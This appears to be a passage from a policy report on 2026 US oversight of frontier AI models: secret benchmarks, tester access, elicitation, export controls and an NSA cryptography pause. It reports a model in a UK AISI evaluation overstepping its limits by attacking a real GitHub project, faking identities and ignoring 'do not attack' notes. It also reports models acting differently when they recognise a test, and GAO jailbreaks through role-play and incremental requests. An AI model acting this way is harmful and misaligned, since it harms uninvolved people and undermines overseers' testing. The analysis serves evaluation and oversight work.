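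The White House has mostly left the checking to private auditors. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord that calls for companies to monitor their models during training and after release. The companies also promised outside audits and supervision by an independent committee of each board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document has no legal force and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. At a meeting on 3 December, companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

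OpenAI has publicly gone furthest in opening its models to outside review. In November it announced that four independent evaluators would get "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones, for signs that they could secretly work against their developers. These private groups may come to know more about OpenAI's internal models than the NSA does.

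Companies can also tell the government what they find. On 2 December the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to the Associated Press's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). This is encouraging evidence that companies will report important findings, though weaker evidence that they will do so when disclosure would embarrass them.

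### How much secrecy the review needs

Hickok (2026) criticizes the classified benchmark in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but gives the main reason for having one, which is that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the benchmark includes unpatched flaws, publishing it would reveal them to criminals. Publication would also make the test unreliable, because a company could train its model on the published tasks to raise its score, or to fail them and so avoid the label.

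These are strong reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they don't justify keeping the threshold secret. OpenAI describes its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", in ordinary words. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI labeled Critical. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

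OpenAI decides for itself whether its models meet that description, which is a weakness. But a rival or an academic can read the description, try the model and argue that the company is wrong. The government could publish a similar description without revealing any test tasks.

Outsiders cannot check whether officials apply a secret threshold consistently. If two companies build models of similar ability and the NSA labels only one, the other model may have scored slightly lower, the NSA may have raised the threshold between the two tests, or an official may have done someone a favour. Even the companies may not know the reason, because the order tells agencies to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

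Christopher Koopman complains that a company can decline the programme but not the label. The order attaches no duties to the label, so its legal effect is smaller than his complaint suggests, but its practical effect could be larger. Once the NSA has labelled a model, officials know that its maker has something dangerous, and they will notice if the company then refuses access. A company deciding whether to cooperate will also remember what happened to Anthropic in June. Under section 5(c), a company that thinks the label is wrong cannot use the order itself as grounds for a lawsuit.

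Critics on the left and right therefore call the system de facto licensing. On the left, the Center for American Progress argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both papers rely mainly on the export controls and on OpenAI's agreement to limit an early release at the government's request. Those events came before officials finished the framework, so they show how much pressure the government can apply but not how the framework works.

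*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It treats a government benchmark that can identify when a model has become dangerous as the foundation for a future mandatory system. If Congress builds on that benchmark, mistakes in it will matter much more than they do now, which is a good reason for someone outside the NSA to look for them early.

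In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already have secure facilities and staff with clearances. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another assessor would add delay and expense, though the centres could save time by checking the benchmark between reviews. The centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which pays them and ended one of the institute's contracts in 2025.

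Liu also wants the Commerce Department's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems the easiest reform to accept. Trusted partners get a powerful tool before their competitors, but a small water company that wants to apply doesn't know what it would have to prove, and publishing the criteria would not help an attacker. It isn't even clear whether allied governments qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican Party getting a new model before an election while the Democratic Party has to wait, though there is no evidence that anything like that has happened.

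Test results are a harder case, because a detailed report on a new model could show criminals what to try. But withholding results also hurts defenders. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from his office, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responds to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. He supports the NSA's role in testing, but points out that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Officials could address both concerns by waiting until a model is on general sale before publishing a short summary of their findings. By then attackers can find out for themselves what the model does, so the summary would mostly help defenders.

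## What government testers can measure

What government testers can learn about a model depends on the kind of access its developer gives them and how hard they test it.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies outside testing by how deeply testers can access the model, how much the developer tells them and how much time they have. The table adapts this classification. "Visible reasoning" means the working that many models write out before they answer.

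| Access | What a tester can find out | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What a customer, or a criminal with an account, can get past the safeguards | Almost nothing |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A thief or dishonest tester would have a willing assistant for an attack |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure came from inability or refusal, and why the model took a particular step | Rivals could train their own models on the reasoning |
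| Permission to retrain | Abilities that safety training has hidden | A leak of the training examples would show others how to strip the safeguards |
| The weights | Hidden behaviour that ordinary questions may never trigger | Theft of the whole product |
| The company's records | What went into training, which weaknesses the company knows about and whether its claims hold up | Loss of trade secrets, and a list of weaknesses for attackers |

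A company can open its records to someone who has no access to the model, so the rows do not always build on one another. There are also levels of access between the rows, such as letting testers see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. A tester could then calculate that the model gives a particular short answer 2 per cent of the time, instead of asking 150 times to see it once. But these probabilities can also reveal the model's size and parts of its design, which companies keep secret.

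Testers can examine a model's internal workings without taking a copy of its weights. The developer can give them remote access to the weights on its own servers or invite them to its offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that these arrangements, together with precautions used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, could probably control the risk of leaks. That seems plausible for government staff with security clearances, although someone at the company still has to supervise them, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

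Time matters as much as depth. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With so little time, testers mostly reuse old tests and find the obvious problems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to allow at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The 30-day maximum in the American Executive Order 14409 is about 21 working days, close to the European minimum.

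Some developers have given government testers much more than ordinary user access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI access to its systems at several stages of development. Testers also received internal security information and data from Anthropic's filters, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Companies that grant such access voluntarily can also withhold it, as the eWeek headline suggests.

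### A cyber evaluation, step by step

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records.

1. *Threat.* The testers write down who the attackers are and what skills, money and time they have. A gang with two competent hackers needs a different test from a foreign intelligence service.
2. *Tasks.* They write short exercises, such as finding a flaw in one program, and build a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the model has to get from an office computer to the records. UK AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need. Its hardest grade calls for up to ten years' work in the field, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.
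3. *Tools.* The model gets the software that a hacker would use, and perhaps a connection to the internet.
4. *Computing budget.* The testers decide how much text the model may read and write in each attempt, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), performance improved with larger budgets up to 100 million tokens, and the gains continued beyond that.
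5. *Repeated runs.* The model tries each task perhaps ten times, from a clean start. The testers record its average success rate and also the number of tasks it solved at least once, since a gang that can keep trying needs only one success.
6. *Scoring.* The testers hide a piece of data among the records, and software checks whether the model has retrieved it. They also note how far each failed run got, and read some of the logs in case the model succeeded through a fault in the test.
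7. *Comparison with human experts.* Some hackers attempt the same tasks with the model, and others without it. If both groups get in equally often and equally fast, the model adds little to the threat, however impressive its own score is.
8. *Report.* The testers state the result together with the budget, the tools, the number of runs and anything they left out.

The omissions can change what a score means. UK AISI's ranges for Mythos Preview, for instance, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that undefended ranges will stop being useful for distinguishing between the strongest models.

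In the United States, outsiders may never see the report. Analysts quoted by Hindustan Times doubted that security agencies would share findings with other researchers the way CAISI had.

### Elicitation

A model may have an ability and still fail a test of it because the testers didn't draw that ability out. Drawing it out is called *elicitation*, and it can involve better prompts, tools, more computing time and sometimes further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats the ability a model demonstrates as a lower bound on what it can do.

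Weak testing lowers that bound and makes the model look safer than it is. The tester might forget to give the model a tool it needs, stop a run just before it would have succeeded, or mistake a refusal for inability.

CAISI came close to such an error in July 2025 while examining ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's team found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. The team later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI was testing the product's security, not the model's own hacking ability, but if the team had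 stopped a little earlier, it would have reported that attackers could not use the flaws.

The effort needed to get past safeguards also varies between models. UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A team that always gave up after one hour would have recorded that improvement as a change from unsafe to safe. The institute's experts also use automated attacks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes them sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

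Testers can never be certain that they have tried hard enough to bring out a system's full ability. One check is to double the computing budget and see whether the score rises. If it does, the first score understated what the system can do. Testers can also have a second team try without seeing the first team's methods.

Testers can put more effort into a test than the question requires. A run with expert prompts and 100 million tokens doesn't show what an amateur could do today. But for an official deciding about a model that will be on sale for a year, a generous effort is safer, because computing gets cheaper and criminals copy each other's methods.

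### A threshold the test can't settle

The NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the benchmark has 60 tasks, and a model counts as covered if it can solve at least 50 per cent of tasks of that kind. A new model solves 27 of the 60, or 45 per cent.

The model narrowly missed the threshold on this test, but its true success rate could still meet it. The 95 per cent range, meaning the true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 32 to 58 per cent. A model that could solve half of all such tasks would solve 27 or fewer in a set of 60 about one time in four.

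| What the testers do | Score | 95% range | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the original test | 27 of 60 (45%) | 32% to 58% | Unsettled |
| Use four times as many tasks | 108 of 240 (45%) | 39% to 51% | Probably below, but still unsettled |
| Use 500 tasks | 225 of 500 (45%) | 41% to 49% | Below |
| Use the original tasks with a larger budget | 33 of 60 (55%) | 42% to 68% | Unsettled |
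| Use the original tasks with a much larger budget | 39 of 60 (65%) | 53% to 77% | Above |

Adding tasks narrows the range slowly, since halving its width takes four times as many tasks. Good cyber tasks take a lot of work to write, and the testers have only 30 days with the model. Running the same 60 tasks repeatedly is easier, but it only averages out the luck in individual attempts. It can't show whether those 60 tasks are unusually hard for this model.

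Unlike a larger test, a larger budget can raise the score itself. The third and fifth rows describe the same model but lead to clear and opposite conclusions. A large test with a small budget can therefore give a precise but misleading result. The rule has to specify the budget, preferably based on the resources a real attacker could have.

The range also assumes that the 60 tasks fairly represent a larger set. If the rule instead covered any model that solves at least 30 of these 60 tasks, a model that solved 27 would not be covered. That rule is easier to apply, but the label could then depend on three tasks.

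Officials also have to decide what to do when a result is inconclusive. They could label every model that isn't clearly below the threshold, which would catch this one, or only models clearly above it, which would not. The choice depends on whether they are more worried about missing a dangerous model or about burdening a harmless one.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It had only ordinary paid accounts, the lowest level of access. The models were the consumer versions then on sale, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

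GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four activated safeguards such as refusals or account suspensions. Investigators got around these with methods such as role-playing and building up to a harmful request in innocent-looking steps. Each chatbot supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO published the results on 18 November but withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan.

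The investigators then checked the answers, a step that many such demonstrations omit. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that they consulted experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect. They also visited sites. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads drawn in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event. GAO called the plans "largely viable", which seems fair, though nobody carried out a complete plan.

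The test also shows why an average refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, since a persistent attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals and keep the few useful answers. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, less than 1 per cent, fell short of its policies, but GAO maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary research. Without that comparison, the test can't measure *uplift*, the extra help a person gets from the model. A plan that takes 12 hours with a chatbot might take 14 hours or 200 hours with a search engine. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

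OpenAI complained that GAO did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators already knew or had found elsewhere. This objection is serious because the investigators did use outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. An attacker who knew less might have got less out of the same chatbot. GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the products.

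All four companies said their safeguards had improved since the test. OpenAI replayed the old prompts on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model refused the ones that had produced the three bad responses. But a real attacker would change the prompt after a refusal, so replaying old prompts is a weak test of a new model. The type of account can also affect the result. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it treats paid American accounts like GAO's as less risky than free or foreign ones.

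GAO's test is good evidence that ordinary customers could get past the safeguards of early 2026 with some effort. The companies did not know about the test, so it also checked whether they would notice. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had finished.

### UK AISI's July 2026 evaluation

UK AISI had much deeper access than GAO when it ran a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026. The developers' filters were off, and the institute gave the models an open internet connection so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The evaluation used seven models and 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges.

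In ten of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

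The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. The institute's staff discovered them on 28 July, after their general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Staff stopped every run within an hour of seeing the alert.

The test had other faults. Errors in some prompts led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended limits. It also had no instruction to leave real people alone. These faults made bad behaviour more likely but don't fully explain it, since Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

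Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included unauthorised actions. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Repeated runs give a reliable rate only if each starts without traces of earlier ones, which is hard to guarantee with a live internet connection.

Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the original log. The model began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The attack was therefore unlikely to be a fluke, at least from that starting point.

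In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI built 100 simulated cyber challenges and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or less.

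They also replayed the original attack after inserting up to 16 pieces of information into the notes that Mythos 5 had kept on its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, though when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

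That gap can mislead testers who only question models. A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have got a reassuring answer.

The researchers could carry out this inquiry because they had deep access, including to the models' full visible reasoning, which they call crucial to understanding the incident. In that reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the maintainer as simulated, on poor grounds. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they could not confirm this without the company's training records. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the low rates for some newer models are hard to interpret.

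UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of runs and changes to test design. Private testers have had similar trouble. Nolan reports that a model from Meta broke into another company's service during a cyber evaluation, after the testing firm Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access.

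Testing a model on an isolated network is safer, but the model can't look up a newly published flaw or download an unusual tool, so it may score lower than it would if a criminal used it with internet access. Testers can reduce some of the difference by copying useful websites and software into the network, but they have to guess in advance which ones the model will need.

### What secret agencies can add

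GAO and UK AISI learned much without needing state secrets. Secret knowledge mainly helps testers choose what to ask and judge the answers. In October 2024, AISI gave this use of secret knowledge as a reason for state bodies to test models alongside private evaluators.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. If a model describes how to build part of a bomb, a company's researchers may not be able to tell whether the design would work, and the law doesn't let the government simply give them the correct answer. Weapons scientists with security clearances can judge the design. They can also recognise when a harmless-looking question is a step towards a weapon, which someone working from published textbooks might miss.

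Government testers can also use what they know about live threats. If an intelligence service discovers that a foreign group is breaking into water plants by an unpublished method, it can build a copy of the plants' equipment and test whether a new model finds the same method unaided. If the model does, other attackers may soon find it too, so the agency has a reason to warn the plants before the model goes on sale. A company testing its own model wouldn't know to try that equipment.

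The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has used some of this knowledge to develop a filter with Anthropic that looks for worrying conversations about nuclear matters. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that Anthropic has deployed the filter on Claude's traffic, and that early data suggest it performs well on real conversations. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

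This kind of cooperation has an advantage over a secret test score because it lets a company act on what the agency knows without learning most of it. An agency can indicate which kinds of questions are dangerous without explaining the physics behind them. But the company then has trouble checking its own filter. Anthropic can see when the filter wrongly flags a student's homework, though it may need the NNSA to recognise when the filter has missed a dangerous question.

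## How agencies delay, restrict or redirect a model

Neither CAISI's agreements nor Executive Order 14409 lets anyone stop a release, so officials who want a developer to wait have to ask, bargain, or use a law that Congress passed for another purpose.

### From a request to an order

The table lists the government's means in order of force.

| Means | Legal basis | Who decides | Notice and appeal | Use on an AI model |
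|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private request | None needed | Any official the company takes seriously | None | GPT-5.6; reportedly, research on breaking encryption |
| Conditions on early access | Executive Order 14409, and whatever the company agrees to | The NSA's director labels the model; officials and the company settle the terms | The company can decline access, but the order provides no appeal against the label | No confirmed case under the August framework |
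| Loss of contracts | Purchasing law and NSPM-11 | The Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads | The contract's own terms, then the courts | Claude, in a dispute over permitted uses |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | A letter can take effect at once, and courts have little power to review it | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
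| Emergency production orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president and officials acting for him | A company can ask for changes, but normally has to comply in the meantime | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one but did not issue it |

A private request is the easiest to make because an official needs no statute, written reasons or evidence. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution lets officials try to persuade a private party but forbids them to use threats to get speech suppressed. A research paper about codes is plainly speech, but it is less clear that releasing a model is. A company would also have to prove that a politely worded request carried a threat.

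Officials can bargain over early access to a model. A company that wants to supply it to a few banks before the public must agree on the list with the government, so officials can hold out for a shorter list or tighter security.

Ending contracts hurts only companies that sell to the government. So far officials have used this power, along with the supply-chain risk designation, to punish a refusal over terms of use. They are not known to have used it to hold back a model they thought too dangerous to release.

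Export controls apply to any American developer. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and court review. A company that challenges a decision in court has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the Act.

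The Defense Production Act, the most forceful of these laws, mostly compels companies to supply products rather than withhold them. It lets the president make a company fill government orders ahead of its other customers' orders, so officials could use it to divert a model, or the computing power behind it, to military work. Keeping a model off the market would take a much bolder reading of the Act. In 2023, President Biden used another part of the Act to make developers report how they trained and tested their largest models, but President Trump revoked that requirement on his first day back in office.

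### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer. The Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep them from any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, so it may have locked out some of the engineers who could have fixed any problem with the models.

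Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no way to serve only them because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Unlike an exporter of aircraft parts, who knows where the goods are going, a chatbot seller may know little more about a customer than an email address and a card number. An export restriction this broad therefore works as a complete ban on a model that anyone can reach online.

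The government cited national security, but what little the public knows about its specific concern comes from Anthropic. In the company's account, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as suggesting that the matter was a "misunderstanding".

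That reason doesn't explain the order well. A jailbreak that defeats Fable 5's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. UK AISI has also found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so one jailbreak could not have distinguished Fable 5 from other models. Officials would have needed to show that this one was unusually easy to use or that it unlocked something unusually dangerous. They published no such evidence, though they may have had it.

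Holmberg (2026) reported on 8 July in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the government had eased the restrictions the week before, so they lasted between 17 and 23 days in their original form. It is unclear what Anthropic changed or promised in return. By 25 July UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests, so at least one foreign government could use it.

Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of American export controls for this kind of purpose. Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe models, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

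### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Anthropic's models were still under restriction when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, citing one unnamed source. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The day before, Sam Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Lutnick's department had issued the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier.

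On 26 June, OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback. This case is better supported than most because OpenAI confirmed the main facts.

Axios's source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The government published nothing from its own tests, so the only public results came from OpenAI. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI rated it below the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk.

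The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI planned the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. The request may have delayed the general release by less than that, because OpenAI had said in June that people would spend two more weeks attacking the model before the full launch. But OpenAI may have scheduled those tests because it had to wait anyway.

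OpenAI still disliked the arrangement. It said government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. But OpenAI fared much better than Anthropic. Both companies waited roughly two or three weeks over similar worries, but OpenAI could serve some customers throughout, prepare a public explanation and launch close to the date it had predicted. A developer comparing the two cases would conclude that agreeing early is better.

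### The pause on code-breaking research

Encryption protects messages and payments because an eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that takes far too long. An AI system that found a shortcut could expose a great deal of data at once, including messages that spies copied years ago but could not read.

In July, Anthropic was still publishing research of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

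The companies instead reported later findings of new weaknesses in encryption privately to the government. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, when the NSA disclosed this on 2 December, an official declined to name the companies and said the agency's warning did not concern the highly theoretical work Anthropic had published earlier that week. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

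Three days later Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

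Much of the rest comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises what sources told the New York Times, and *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises what sources told Reuters. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a third account, for Axios.

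| | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| The findings | Weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The companies have not broken encryption, but plausibly could with enough computing power |
| The NSA's part | The companies reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when | The agency asked for a pause, and wanted a small team that works closely with it to do any further research |
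| What the companies did | They restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates | Anthropic has held off since October, Google nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI has paused too |
| What may follow | A faster move to the newer standards | Security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for the NSA at important findings |

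The joint statement does not mention a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) takes it as apparent confirmation that the companies are still testing, but Reuters' sources say they have stopped. Both could be right if a small team at each company is still testing under NSA supervision. VandeHei thinks it is unclear whether every company complied. If the sources have the months right, Anthropic's pause had lasted between five weeks and two months by early December. Nobody has announced an end date.

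VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the research. But the companies quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A pause does protect against theft, because it leaves no new research to steal, but it does little against a rival with an equally good model. It makes more sense as a way to give banks and governments a few months to replace their encryption than as a permanent rule.

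The proposed first look deserves more suspicion because the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay secret and unrepaired. Reuters could not establish whether the agency has formal requirements in mind or who would enforce them.

### The models that officials reportedly rejected

In his article of 6 December, VandeHei claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it.

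He gives no source, company, model or date for the claim. "Several" might mean little more than Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which officials restricted publicly, or it might include models that companies shelved before anyone outside had heard of them. "Rejected" could mean that officials told a company not to release a model, sent back an early version for better safeguards, or declined to let agencies use it.

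The first half of his claim is easy to believe, since OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch and several companies took their cryptography findings to the NSA. If the second half meant an effective veto over models the public has never heard of, it would be the most important fact about American oversight of AI. One article without a named source can't establish that, and the companies that could confirm it have reasons to keep quiet.

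### When professors sent their papers to the NSA

The NSA had tried to restrain civilian work on codes before. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing serious cryptography, including methods that let two strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which ran some of the conferences on the subject, that publication might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, but researchers took his letter as a threat. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted both after protests.

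In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the arms rules to license academic publication would violate the First Amendment, so the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, looked for an agreement. In 1980, with the agency's encouragement, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, assembled a group of academics called the Public Cryptography Study Group. The group proposed an experiment in February 1981.

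Under the group's plan, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask the author to change or delete passages or to delay the paper, and would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. If the two sides disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would give advice. The author could then publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage research.

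Some authors sent the NSA their papers, and it asked for few changes. The practice faded because it depended on goodwill and delayed authors' papers without benefiting them. Researchers abroad had no reason to take part, and the field soon produced more papers than one agency could read. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet. During the 1990s the argument shifted to exports of encryption software.

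The present pause resembles that arrangement in some ways. The NSA again has no clear power to stop the work, so it asks, and the people it asks know the government could try something harsher. In 1980 the harsher option was new legislation, and now it might be a letter from the Commerce Department. The agency also has the same two interests in the result.

But the NSA asked the professors only to show it finished papers, while it has reportedly asked the companies to stop most of the research. No published document gives the companies a committee to appeal to or a right to go ahead regardless. They are also easier to pressure, because an AI developer may want defence business, early-access status and permission to serve foreign customers, whereas a tenured professor with no government contract could ignore the NSA with little consequence.

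The agency also has fewer parties to persuade than in the 1980s, when it had to win over hundreds of authors. Only a few companies now have models that can do this work, so a pause could hold for a while. Merkle's paper became public because one person copied it, but a pause would eventually fail even if every researcher kept the secret. Anyone who trains a model of similar ability may find the same weakness.

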